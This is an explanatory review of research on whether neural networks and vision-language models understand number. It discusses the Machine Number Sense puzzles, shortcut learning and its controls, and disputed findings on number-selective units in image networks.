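# Do neural networks grasp number or only surface patterns? Evidence from visual arithmetic and counting puzzles

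## What number puzzles in pictures test

A number puzzle in pictures is a problem whose numbers appear in an image, either as digits or as things to count. Psychologists have long given such puzzles to children and animals. Artificial intelligence researchers now give them to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Networks solve some of these puzzles, but researchers disagree about whether this shows some grasp of number or whether the networks have only learned features of the pictures that usually accompany the right answer.

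*Machine Number Sense* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, a puzzle made up of three pictures, called panels. The numbers in the first panel add up to 76 (54 + 22), as do those in the second (67 + 9). The third panel holds 17 and a gap, so the missing number is 59. The panels contain only numbers and geometric shapes, with no plus sign, so the solver has to discover the arithmetic relation they share.

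A solver can reach 59 by working out that relation. The differences within the two complete panels are 32 and 58, which do not match, but both sums are 76, so the number paired with 17 must be 59. A solver can also guess an answer that comes up often. The numbers in these puzzles run from 1 to 99, so a blind guess is right about once in 99 tries. But if 59 were the answer to one puzzle in twenty, a solver that always answered 59 would score 5 percent without looking at a single picture. Finally, a solver that has met thousands of earlier puzzles can recall one that looks much the same, perhaps with 17 in the same corner of the same triangle, and repeat its answer. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which method the solver used.

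### What a solver needs

Even a solver that works the puzzle out needs several abilities, and a failure in any of them makes the answer wrong. Before it can do anything numerical, it has to visually distinguish the digits 5 and 4 from the lines of the shape around them or, on a page of dots, each dot from its neighbours.

Numerosity is the number of items in a set, regardless of their size, colour or arrangement, so seven ants and seven elephants have the same numerosity. The puzzle above doesn't involve numerosity, because it shows 54 as two digits rather than as 54 things. A picture of scattered dots tests mainly numerosity.

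A number symbol is a digit or number word that stands for a quantity. Lautrey (2018) stresses in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, a review of how children build up number, that this link is arbitrary. Nothing in the shape of a 7 resembles seven things. A network can therefore learn to tell images of 7 from images of 9 without any information that 9 is more than 7. A 7 may also give a position in a series instead of an amount. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two uses as "how many?" and "which position?".

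The puzzles also test the operations, which are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the relations between positions, meaning which numbers belong together and in what order. In some of the Machine Number Sense puzzles, the numbers in a panel fall into groups, each with its own calculation. The numbers in a group tend to be next to each other or in symmetrical places, so the symmetry of the drawing can be a clue to the calculation. *DARR* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which order matters, a picture with the numbers 5, 56, 2 and 14, whose relation is 5 + 56 / 2 / 14 = 7. A solver that has the right operations but swaps the 56 and the 2 gets a fraction slightly above 5.

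A wrong answer alone is hard to interpret, because the network may have misread 54 as 34, or it may have correctly added the wrong pair of numbers.

### Estimating and counting

People have more than one way to tell how many things are in a set. Most adults can recognize three coins on a table at a glance, without counting. Psychologists call this subitizing, the immediate and nearly error-free recognition of up to about four items. Beyond that limit, each extra item adds much more to response time. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, younger adults took about 52 milliseconds longer for each extra dot up to roughly three dots, and about 359 milliseconds longer for each dot after that. The exact limit is disputed. According to *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*, the psychologists who coined the word in 1949 put it at six items, and a later proposal put it at three.

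People estimate the size of larger sets using the approximate number sense, and the error grows with the quantity. Experimenters measure it by flashing two groups of dots too briefly to count and asking which group has more. With infants, they show sets of one size until the baby loses interest, then change the number. Lautrey reports that a six-month-old used to sets of 8 dots reacts when the number rises to 16, but not when it rises by less. At nine months, a rise to 12 is enough, and adults can tell 7 from 8.

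In the usual model, a person's estimates of a quantity n scatter around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w, the Weber fraction, describes how sharp that person's sense of number is (*Ratio effect slope can sometimes be an appropriate metric* sets out the details). With w = 0.15, estimates of 10 dots scatter by about 1.5 and estimates of 100 dots by about 15. This is why 8 and 16 are easy to tell apart while 100 and 108 are not, though both pairs differ by 8.

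Exact answers for larger sets take a procedure. In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel described counting by five principles, which Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, have since used to examine the counting of AI models. Picture a tray with three cups and two spoons:

- One-to-one: each item gets exactly one number word. A child who touches one cup twice arrives at six.
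- Stable order: the words come in the same sequence every time. "One, two, four, three, five" today and the usual order tomorrow breaks the rule, even if the total comes out right.
- Cardinality: the last word, "five", is the size of the whole set and not a name for the last spoon.
- Abstraction: anything can go into the count, so cups and spoons together make five things.
- Order-irrelevance: starting with the spoons also gives five.

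Children learn to count a row of objects before they understand that counting from the other end gives the same total. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds could generally say how many ducks stood in a row, but only children aged five and over could say how many there would be if they counted from the other end.

### Five tests of a number concept

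None of these abilities alone amounts to understanding number. A usable definition has to describe observable behavior, so we define a number concept as the ability that the following five tests measure.

1. The answer stays the same when only appearance changes. The model for this is a task by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, which *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* describes. A child sees two rows with equally many objects, and the experimenter spreads one row out. Young children think that the longer row now has more; at six or seven they no longer do. For a network, the experimenter recolours the dots, moves them around or flips the whole picture.

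2. The answer changes when only the number changes. A network that answers "five" to every picture passes the first test perfectly and fails this one. The difficulty lies in the word "only". A sixth dot adds ink to the page and crowds it, so a network could respond to ink. Shrinking the dots keeps the total area fixed, but then dot size changes with number, and a fair test needs several versions of each picture.

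3. Adding one item raises the answer by one. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, put four toy frogs in a box, closed it, added another and asked the child whether there were now five or six. A network whose answer jumps from 20 to 23 when one dot joins the picture has registered "more" and missed "one more".

4. Sets, digits and words agree. Seven dots, the digit 7 and the word "seven" should all lead to the same quantity, in either direction. The direction can matter a good deal. Lautrey describes an experiment in which children who could not yet count out large sets handed over more objects for larger number words, yet did not produce larger words when they saw larger sets.

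5. Operations work on new numbers. Memory is no help if the numbers are unfamiliar. In *Everything is Infinite*, researchers told children the word for a number in an invented "Mobi" language and asked which came next, so that a child could not rely on the memorised English list alone. A network that has trained on 54 + 22 should likewise manage pairs that never occurred in its training.

Passing is a matter of degree, and a solver can pass one test while failing another. Sarnecka and Carey asked 73 children between two and four years old to give a toy dinosaur a certain number of plastic lemons. Of these, 37 gave the right number for only some of the number words they knew. Nearly all of the 37 could recite the numbers to ten, and most could point once to each object in a row. But they did not use this counting routine to produce a set, and only 6 of them ever counted the lemons aloud. The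 other 36 children could supply five or six lemons on request. They were the only ones to do better than guessing when the frog task began with four or five frogs, and even they made many mistakes.

The same study found children answering a number question correctly just by repeating the last word they had heard. The experimenter counted the vegetables on a hidden card aloud and then asked how many there were. Children who could not reliably hand over five lemons still answered correctly 68 percent of the time. Psychologists call this strategy the last-word rule, and it works so well on the "how many?" question that some think the question leads researchers to overestimate what children know.

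### Networks, shortcuts and controls

A neural network receives a picture as a grid of brightness values. It passes these values through layers of simple arithmetic that contain many adjustable numbers, and the last layer produces an answer. In training, the network processes examples with known answers, and after each batch an algorithm changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify how to reach an answer, so the network may learn any regularity that lowers the error. If the network chooses from a list of 99 labels, it starts without the information that 59 is next to 60. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can show it a page of dots and type "How many dots are there?".

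A network can memorise the answers it trained on, so researchers score it on a separate test set of puzzles. They then compare the score with the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which depends on the number of answers offered. Li and colleagues offer eight candidate pictures per puzzle, so guessing yields 12.5 percent, whereas the frog task offers two answers, so guessing yields 50 percent. A score of 40 percent would therefore be well above chance on Li and colleagues' puzzles but below chance on the frog task.

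A separate test set does not settle whether a network grasps number, because if it comes from the same source as the training set, a cue that gives away the answer in one will usually give it away in the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under harder conditions. In number puzzles, a shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Judging by the amount of ink instead of the number of items is one example, and the last-word rule is another. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper that discusses benchmarks for language models, describes as whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure.

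*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. He could perform even when his trainer was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst's changes to the test were controls, because they removed this shortcut but left the sums as solvable as before. Testing Hans without his trainer was also a control, but a control rules out only the cue it removes, and Hans could still read other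 questioners' faces.

Researchers use generated benchmarks, tests whose items a program makes from explicit rules, in large part because they make controls much easier. The program can vary one factor at a time, adding a dot while the colours stay fixed, or keeping the numbers and changing the shapes. It can also reserve certain numbers or layouts for the test, and each item comes with a known right answer. A program can also produce puzzles in large numbers. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, note that the puzzles people had drawn by hand for intelligence tests were far too few to train a modern network.

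A program that generates puzzles can introduce shortcuts as well as remove them. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe the case of RAVEN, a generated benchmark in which the solver picks the missing picture in a grid from a row of candidates. A network named CoPINet solved it almost perfectly. Other researchers then found a bias in how the program generated the candidates and released a corrected version, I-RAVEN, which has the same kind of grids but generates the candidates differently. CoPINet did much worse on I-RAVEN.

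### Three views

Researchers have used these puzzles, with controls of varying quality, to reach three views of what networks learn. Zhang and colleagues hold that networks learn surface patterns, visual features that go with the right answers, and miss the quantities that the digits stand for. A second group holds that networks have a sense of number, because units that respond to the number of items form inside them even without training in counting. Jia and colleagues hold that vision-language models (VLMs) estimate quantities and lack a procedure for counting them.

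## The case that networks learn surface patterns

The case for this view starts with Machine Number Sense, the benchmark that included the puzzle in which 17 and a gap had to add up to 76. Zhang and colleagues built it and tested four neural networks, two search programs and a group of people on it. The best network solved about a quarter of the puzzles, and the people solved more than three quarters. Low scores alone would show only that the networks failed, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks did about as well on panels with eight numbers as on panels with three, whereas people and search programs did worse on the larger panels. They take this as a sign that the networks were not working with numbers at all.

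### How the program makes a puzzle

The program that generates the puzzles follows an And-Or Graph, a grammar that works like a branching list of choices. At an Or-node, the program picks one of several options. At an And-node, it splits the puzzle into parts and has to fill in all of them. Its first pick is one of three layouts:

- Combination: two or three whole shapes. Two shapes overlap or one contains the other, and three shapes touch.
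- Composition: several small shapes that together form a line, a cross, a triangle, a square or a circle.
- Partition: one shape that lines divide into parts.

Each layout leads to an And-node with two parts, a drawing and a calculation. For the drawing, the program picks a shape (triangle, square, circle, hexagon or rectangle) and an arrangement. For the calculation, it picks the operations, a target number for the result, and a way of grouping the numbers. The three panels of a puzzle share all these choices and differ only in their numbers.

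A holistic puzzle uses all the numbers in a panel in a single calculation, while an analytic puzzle splits them into two, three or four groups, each with its own calculation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk reproduce an analytic puzzle with eight numbers in a panel. The top left number minus the bottom right one is 16, and the other three pairs of opposite numbers also differ by 16. A solver that spots these pairs has four short subtractions to do instead of a single calculation with eight numbers.

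The program chooses the numbers last, using what Zhang and colleagues call a calculation tree. It starts from the target and works backwards, splitting each number into two until every place in the panel has one. Another of the puzzles in Małkiński and Mańdziuk has 20, 16, a gap and 21 in its last panel, and the program could have made it as follows:

1. It picks the partition layout and divides a shape into four parts, which gives four places for numbers.
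2. It picks holistic grouping and the calculation (left − top) × right + bottom.
3. It draws the target, 77.
4. The last operation is the addition, so it splits 77 into 56 + 21. The 21 goes to the bottom.
5. It splits 56 into 4 × 14. The 14 goes to the right.
6. It splits 4 into 20 − 16, which fills the left and the top.
7. It returns to 77 and finds new numbers for the other two panels, for instance (15 − 8) × 9 + 14.
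8. It removes the 14 from the last panel. This is the answer.

Every number in the tree must be an integer from 1 to 99, including the 56 and the 4, which never appear in the picture. If this is impossible, as when a target of 1 has to be the sum of two such numbers, the program discards the puzzle and starts again.

In this puzzle, lines cross the middle of the shape, so the target, 77, stays hidden and is the same in all three panels. When the middle has room, the program prints the target there as a hint, but gives each panel a different target.

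### The scores

The four networks were standard designs for image problems at the time. The convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture, received the three panels stacked into one input. The LSTM, which is designed for sequences, received them one after another. The relation network compares pairs of image features. ResNet is a much deeper convolutional network that had done well at classifying photographs. A public reimplementation of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark takes panels of 80 by 80 pixels and returns a score for each of the 99 possible answers.

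The first search program received the numbers in each panel and tried calculations until it solved the puzzle or reached a limit of up to 10,000 steps. The second also received the layout, so it could try likely groupings and orders first. The people had no extensive training and had to work out the relation from the two complete panels.

| Accuracy (%) | CNN | LSTM | Relation network | ResNet | Search, numbers only | Search with layout | People |
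|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, holistic | 25.25 | 24.57 | 27.05 | 27.90 | 62.98 | 64.38 | 66.82 |
| Combination, analytic | 19.65 | 21.10 | 20.47 | 24.22 | 56.83 | 56.08 | 93.64 |
| Composition, holistic | 22.53 | 22.21 | 22.93 | 23.42 | 22.17 | 29.81 | 61.36 |
| Composition, analytic | 20.07 | 20.12 | 20.27 | 23.73 | 53.73 | 61.84 | 78.18 |
| Partition, holistic | 24.44 | 23.36 | 25.81 | 26.61 | 51.29 | 59.70 | 77.27 |
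| Partition, analytic | 23.25 | 23.83 | 23.64 | 27.78 | 71.60 | 67.59 | 88.18 |
| Mean | 22.71 | 22.16 | 22.96 | 25.29 | 52.15 | 56.70 | 77.58 |

ResNet's scores lie within five points of each other. The search program without the layout scored from 22 to 72 percent, and it did slightly worse than all four networks on holistic composition puzzles.

Panels held between two and eight numbers. All four networks were most accurate with two numbers, and their accuracy stayed about the same from three upwards. People got gradually worse as the panels held more numbers. Search accuracy dropped sharply beyond four numbers, and people outperformed search only on those larger panels.

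The growth in possible calculations accounts for the drop. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, 64 choices of operations between them, and five ways to place the parentheses, which makes 7,680 calculations. Five numbers allow 430,080. If each step tries one calculation, 10,000 steps cover every possibility for four numbers but only about 2 percent of them for five.

The human scores are imprecise, though they are given to two decimal places. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people took part, but all six scores are whole multiples of 1/220, which would fit 220 answers per puzzle type, perhaps from 22 people who each solved ten puzzles of each type. With so few answers, the margin of error is at least six points either way, so people's small lead over search on holistic combination puzzles (66.82 against 64.38 percent) could be chance. Their lead over the networks is at least 37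 points on every puzzle type, which is too large to be chance.

It is also unclear what a perfect solver would score, because two complete panels can fit more than one relation. Suppose the first panel holds 6, 2 and 3, and the second holds 8, 1 and 2. In both panels, the numbers add up to 11, and the first number times the second, divided by the third, is 4. If the last panel holds 4, a gap and 3, the missing number is 4 under the first relation and 3 under the second. The program counts only one of these answers as correct, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes such puzzles.

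### The argument from flat scores

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks fall short in "symbolic processing and concept understanding". Set out in steps, with the third left mostly unspoken in the original, their reasoning is this:

1. The networks score about the same on holistic and analytic puzzles, whatever the layout.
2. They score about the same however many numbers a panel holds.
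3. A solver that treats the numbers as quantities and applies operations to them finds some groupings easier than others and does worse as numbers are added. Search programs and people both behave like this.
4. So the networks work in some other way. They extract visual features from the whole picture at once and do not turn these into quantities and operations.

The claim about grouping is roughly right, but grouping may have had a small effect on the networks, in the opposite direction to its effect on people. The relation network scored 27.05 percent on holistic combination puzzles and 20.47 percent on analytic ones, or about a quarter fewer right answers. Across four networks and three layouts, scores were higher on the holistic version in nine of twelve cases, while people did better on the analytic version of all three layouts. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of test puzzles,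 which is needed to judge whether the networks' difference is more than noise.

The claim about the number of integers also holds, apart from the better scores with two. It is harder to interpret, because the search program and people may do worse on longer panels for reasons that have little to do with quantities. The search program treats 54 as a quantity in both a two-number panel and an eight-number panel, but it fails on the longer one because it runs out of steps. People have to keep intermediate results in mind while they try out relations. For both, the difficulty is finding an unknown calculation among many, and a solver could grasp the numbers well and still be bad at that.

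A solver could also process the numbers in parallel, with the same amount of work for every picture, and still add them correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat scores to parallel processing, but that explanation doesn't establish whether the network is computing a sum.

The last step combines two claims, that the networks did not calculate and that they did not represent number. Their scores support the first fairly well but are much weaker evidence for the second, because a network that read 54 as a quantity but could not find the relation would also fail these puzzles. Of the five tests of a number concept, Machine Number Sense mainly addresses the fifth, whether operations work on new numbers. Its panels contain digits and no sets to count, so it cannot show whether a network's answer stays the same when the colour changes or goes up by one when an item is added.

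### What guessing would score

The results include no score for guessing. The networks could learn from their training puzzles which answers are common, so their score of 22 percent should be compared with that of a program that always gives the most common answer, rather than with the 1 percent expected from blind guessing.

The rules for choosing numbers make some answers far more common than others. For a panel with two numbers, a division and a target of 60, the program must choose two numbers no larger than 99 whose quotient is 60. Since 120 ÷ 2 is out of range, the only option is 60 ÷ 1. The same is true of every target from 50 to 99, so the second number has to be 1 in more than half of all division cases. Multiplication has a similar bias. For example, 53 is prime, so the only options for that target are 1 × 53 and 53 × 1. Addition favours small numbers more mildly, because small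 targets allow only small numbers, while large targets allow both small and large ones.

The strength of the bias depends on details that the description of the program does not specify. Suppose every target from 1 to 99 is equally likely and the program chooses evenly among the pairs that produce it. The second number is then 1 in about 5 percent of additions and subtractions, 28 percent of multiplications and 65 percent of divisions. If the four operations are equally common and the second number is always missing, always answering "1" solves about 26 percent of two-number puzzles. If the first number is missing half the time, it solves about 17 percent. If the program also draws a new target whenever a pair does not fit, these two figures drop to about 11 and 9 percent.

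These figures apply only to the simplest puzzles, but all are far above 1 percent, and the higher ones are close to what the networks scored. The six puzzles that Małkiński and Mańdziuk reproduce have the answers 1, 1, 77, 47, 14 and 30. In one, the solver must complete 15 ÷ ? = 15, and in another, the last panel reads 21 × 1 ÷ 21 × ? = 77. Six examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they confirm that the program produces such trivial calculations.

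Counting how often each answer occurs, for each puzzle type and panel size, would largely settle what the networks learned. If the most common answer makes up about 20 percent of the answers in each group, the networks learned little more than to give that answer, and their scores were flat because its share was flat. They would then have used hardly anything in the pictures, not even surface patterns. If the most common answer makes up only 5 percent, the networks learned something useful from the pictures, and it would be worth finding out what.

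### What the search programs were spared

The search programs received the numbers as numerical values, along with the four operations and the information that the panels shared a calculation. The networks received only pixels and one correct answer per puzzle, so they had to learn to read the numbers as well as find the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues list this difference first among their reasons for the gap between search and networks. But it makes the gap hard to interpret, because misread digits would also have lowered the networks' scores. They suggest that ResNet had a small lead because a deeper network may be better at telling number symbols apart. If so, some of the other networks' errors came from misreading digits rather than from arithmetic. It would have helped to also test networks that receive the numbers as symbols, as the search programs did, and a search program that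 has to rely on a digit reader.

The comparison shows that about half the puzzles can be solved from the numbers alone, given enough attempts. The networks were about as accurate as the search program after at most 100 steps, or 50 steps with the layout. Li and colleagues object that a benchmark open to brute-force search can hardly measure reasoning. On their own eight-option dataset, the accuracy of later networks ranged from chance to 55 percent.

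Zhang and colleagues also conclude that information about the layout brings a "sharp performance gain". It raised the search program's score by 4.55 points on average. The gain was about 8 points on both kinds of composition puzzle and on holistic partition puzzles, but only 1.4 points on holistic combination puzzles. The score fell by 0.75 points on analytic combination puzzles and by 4.01 points on analytic partition puzzles. These drops are a problem for the argument, because the layout shows which numbers belong together, and that matters most in analytic puzzles. The way the program used the layout must have made it miss calculations that it would otherwise have found.

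### Whether a network can learn arithmetic from pixels

A network had already learned an operation from pictures of numbers five years earlier, so the trouble does not lie in the pixels themselves. Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, trained a small network with three hidden layers of 256 units on pairs of pictures that each showed a seven-digit number. The network had to produce a third picture showing their sum, and it started without any information about digits or addition.

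The network learned addition from 150,000 examples. The numbers ranged from 0 to 4,999,999, which allows 25 trillion possible pairs, so it could not have passed the test by memorizing answers. On new pairs, it got 1.9 percent of the digits wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, about 87 percent of its seven-digit sums were entirely correct. A network of the same design trained on subtraction got 3.2 percent of the digits wrong.

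Hoshen and Peleg also looked at how the network added. Units in the first layer responded to a particular digit in a particular place, such as a 2 at the far left, and units in the last layer drew a particular digit in a particular place. The layers between them had to link the input digits to the output digits. Any two digits in the same column can give only two results. For example, 3 and 4 give 7, or 8 if the column to the right carries a one. The network therefore had to learn ten digits, their sums and when to carry.

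One could reply that the network learned a set of links between digit shapes, which has little to do with quantity. The setup gives this reply some support, because the digits always had the same font and position, and the network would have learned just as well if the experimenters had scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. However, the links produce correct sums for numbers that were not in its training data, as the fifth test of a number concept requires. Children who add in columns also rely on a short list of digit sums and a rule for carrying.

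The task was much easier than Machine Number Sense in one respect, because each network learned a single operation, whereas a solver of Machine Number Sense has to discover a new calculation in each puzzle from two examples. The approach also failed on multiplication, where 71.5 percent of the digits were wrong even after Hoshen and Peleg added two more layers.

Hoshen and Peleg's most useful result for judging Machine Number Sense comes from Roman numerals, which they extended with invented symbols to write numbers up to 9,999,999. When the network was given pictures of these numerals, it got 74.3 percent of digits wrong. When Hoshen and Peleg instead gave it each numeral as a symbol and removed the layers that had processed the images, the error fell to 0.7 percent. A network of this kind could learn the arithmetic, but not the arithmetic and the reading together. For multiplication, the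 same change lowered the error only to 37.6 percent, so there the arithmetic itself was a problem. The published scores don't show which of these two patterns the four networks tested on Machine Number Sense would have followed if they had been given symbols instead of pictures.

### Newer models

The scores on Machine Number Sense are dated, because they come from networks that were small by the standards of 2026. ResNet, the deepest, had 18 layers and started from random values, so it had to learn everything from the puzzles, including what a digit looks like. A vision-language model has already been trained on a vast number of texts and pictures, many of which contain digits and sums. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a model from 2025 or 2026 on Machine Number Sense itself. The public reimplementation adapts two later network designs to the puzzles but gives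 no scores for them.

The closest evidence comes from PuzzleVQA, a similar benchmark whose puzzles also come from a program and ask for a missing element. In *The Jumping Reasoning Curve*, Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025) tested three OpenAI models on it without giving them answer choices. On puzzles about numbers alone, GPT-4-Turbo solved 82.5 percent, GPT-4o 84.5 percent and o1, a December 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, 96.5 percent. On puzzles that combined numbers with shapes, which are more like those of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo solved 31.5 percent, GPT-4o 20.0 percent and o1 78.0 percent.

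These figures make it hard to argue that neural networks in general cannot find a numerical relation in a picture, but they don't replace a test on Machine Number Sense. The 200 puzzles in each category come from only two templates, so a model that can handle two kinds of puzzle can get a nearly perfect score. The models could also settle on a relation too soon. In one example, a hexagon is divided into six slices, five with numbers and one blank. o1 found that three of the numbers added up to 14, applied the same total to the other three slices, and answered 7 instead of the correct 9.

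*VisNumBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a range of visual tasks involving number. All of them scored well below human level. Larger and more capable models did only modestly better, and models built for mathematics showed no significant improvement.

Newer models also lack the flat scores that Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures how accuracy changes with arithmetic load, a score for how demanding a multiplication is. Accuracy falls as the load rises for every model and every form of input. When the problems are written as digits in text, the fitted accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash drops to 50 percent at a load of 53.4, and that of GPT-5.4 at 68.6. Giving Gemini the digits as an image made almost no difference, lowering its 50 percent point to 52.9.

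A model that had memorised the products of small numbers and guessed at the rest would show such a decline, although by the 2020 reasoning the decline would suggest that these models work with quantities and operations, as people and search programs do.

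## The case that networks have a sense of number

Supporters of this view show networks pictures of dots rather than digits, and study what happens inside the networks instead of judging them by their answers. A network is made of units, each of which outputs a single value, called its activity. In several networks that were not trained to count, researchers have found units whose activity depends on how many items a picture contains. If their activity does not also depend on the size and position of the items, a sense of number could be a by-product of processing images, in networks and perhaps in animals too.

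### Units that respond to number

Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a "Visual Number Sense" in Hierarchical Generative Models*, trained a network with two hidden layers on 51,200 black-and-white images, each with up to 32 randomly placed objects of varying size. The images had no labels, and the network learned only to encode and reconstruct them. Even so, some units came to track number and others size. According to the review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, the activity of the number units changed steadily in one direction as the number of objects increased. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* describes how Stoianov and Zorzi then trained a simple read-out layer on the network's activity to compare numbers. The layer's errors followed the same pattern as those of people and animals. But the training images showed only sets of objects, so number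 was one of the few things that varied from one image to the next.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, avoided this problem by training their network on photographs. It learned from about 1.2 million of them to sort the main object into one of 1,000 categories, and it did so correctly for 49.9 percent of new photographs. Nasr and colleagues then removed the part that names objects and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of dots. The pictures covered 16 numbers (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three sets that differed in how the dots looked, with seven pictures of each number in each set.

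Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6 percent) counted as number-selective. Their activity varied with number at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such strong variation less than once in a hundred times. It also showed no significant effect of the picture set, either on its own or in combination with number.

Each of the number-selective units that Nasr and colleagues studied responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further from it, much like neurons recorded in monkeys. Most of the units preferred small numbers, with 2,804 preferring 1, 2, 4 or 6 dots and only 19 preferring 22. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge from the units' activity whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right on 81 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

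Jang, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST found that such units don't even require training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), they shuffled the adjustable numbers within each layer of AlexNet, an image network, which destroyed what it had learned. Some units still responded selectively to number. The team published its full results in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) reports that these units' responses were enough to compare two numbers even when total area or dot size was misleading.

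The KAIST team traced the tuned units to simpler ones in earlier layers, whose activity only rises or only falls as the number of dots increases. Suppose one such unit responds to one, two, three, four and five dots with 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another with 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3. A later unit that adds the two gets 6, 7, 8, 7 and 6, so it responds most to three dots. Random connections will produce some combinations like this. Nasr and colleagues found few rising or falling units in their own network, and switching them off left the tuned units intact. However, they searched only among units that had already passed their test of selectivity, so they would not have switched off a rising unit that also reacted to dot size.

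### Why other cues can stand in for number

Extra dots also change the amount of ink and the crowding on the page, and two equations show how these cues are tied to number:

total area = number of items × area of one item

number of items = density × area inside the outline

The outline, or convex hull, is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the items. Keeping one visual property constant makes another vary with number. For instance, adding items within the same outline makes them more crowded, and adding items at the same density makes the outline grow.

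*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes pictures in which the items always cover 250,000 square pixels in total. Four items measure 250 by 250 pixels each, 25 measure 100 by 100, and 100 measure 50 by 50. A solver can't judge the number by total area, but it can work it out from the size of a single item. In the benchmark's standard pictures, every item measures 50 by 50 pixels, so item size is no help, but the number can be calculated from the total area, which is always 2,500 times as large.

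No single control can therefore remove every cue. But researchers can require the same answer across pictures that hold different cues constant, so that a solver relying on just one cue fails on some of them. Nasr and colleagues use three picture sets to do this. In the standard set, the dots have a radius of about 7 pixels, so total area grows with number. In the second set, total area is always 1,200 square pixels and the average distance between dots is nearly constant, so the average dot covers 300 square pixels when there are four dots and 40 when there are thirty. In the third set, the outline around the group is constant for all but the smallest numbers, while the shapes of the dots vary.

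A unit that tracks total area would respond to number in the standard set but not in the second set. The statistical test should then detect this difference and exclude the unit, but only if there are enough pictures.

Networks trained on photographs may also have learned how the number of objects correlates with their size and spacing in ordinary scenes. Testolin (2024) describes a way to measure these correlations in large image collections and cautions that findings from dot patterns may not hold for natural scenes.

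### The objection that there were too few pictures

Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), repeated the analysis with more pictures. The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6 percent with seven pictures for each combination of number and set to about 2 percent with 20 pictures and zero with 80. They conclude that the original result came from testing a very large number of units on far too few pictures.

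If none of the 37,632 units responded to number, about 376 would still meet the first condition by chance at p < 0.01, and about 370 of those would also meet the second. Nasr and colleagues would have needed a threshold of about 0.0000003 to keep the risk of even one unit passing by chance at 1 percent. But they found 3,601 units, nearly ten times as many as expected by chance. The units are not independent, since many apply the same filter to different parts of the picture. This makes the number that pass by chance less predictable but doesn't raise its average.

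Luck also can't explain why the share fell to zero. The chance of a lucky pass is 1 percent with either seven or eighty pictures per combination, so the share should have levelled off at around 1 percent.

The second condition better explains the drop to zero, because more pictures make it harder to meet. Suppose a unit's average activity differs between two picture sets by a fifth of its standard deviation. With seven pictures per combination, each set has 112 pictures, and the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, too small to be significant. With eighty, each set has 1,280 pictures, the same difference is 5 times its standard error, and the test excludes the unit. The drop suggests that practically every unit reacts to the appearance of the dots to some extent. This refutes the claim that single units respond to number regardless of appearance, but they may still respond to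 number along with other things.

Zhang and Wu also ran the original test on a network with random settings, and 12.8 percent of its units passed, more than in the trained network. They consider this absurd and take it as proof that the method is flawed, whereas the KAIST team presents a similar finding as a discovery about the origin of number sense. Both readings are possible because even a random network responds differently to different pictures, and pictures with more dots differ systematically from those with fewer. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted Zhang and Wu's paper, wondered whether the result should also lower confidence in the number neurons that experimenters have recorded in animals.

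*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) does not discuss the objection, but its data are relevant. Nasr and Nieder used 600 pictures of zero to four dots, 40 per combination, and 10.47 percent of the trained network's units passed. Before training, 16.91 percent passed, though their responses were much more variable. Zhang and Wu's curve is already below about 2 percent at 40 pictures, so the two results look hard to reconcile.

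Two differences in method may account for some of the gap. Nasr and Nieder added random noise to the network's activity, which makes small effects of appearance harder to detect. They also included blank pictures, which are the same in all three sets and differ from every other picture in ink as well as in number. Because a network could identify a blank picture by its lack of ink, the 96.6 percent accuracy on comparisons involving zero is weak evidence of a concept of zero.

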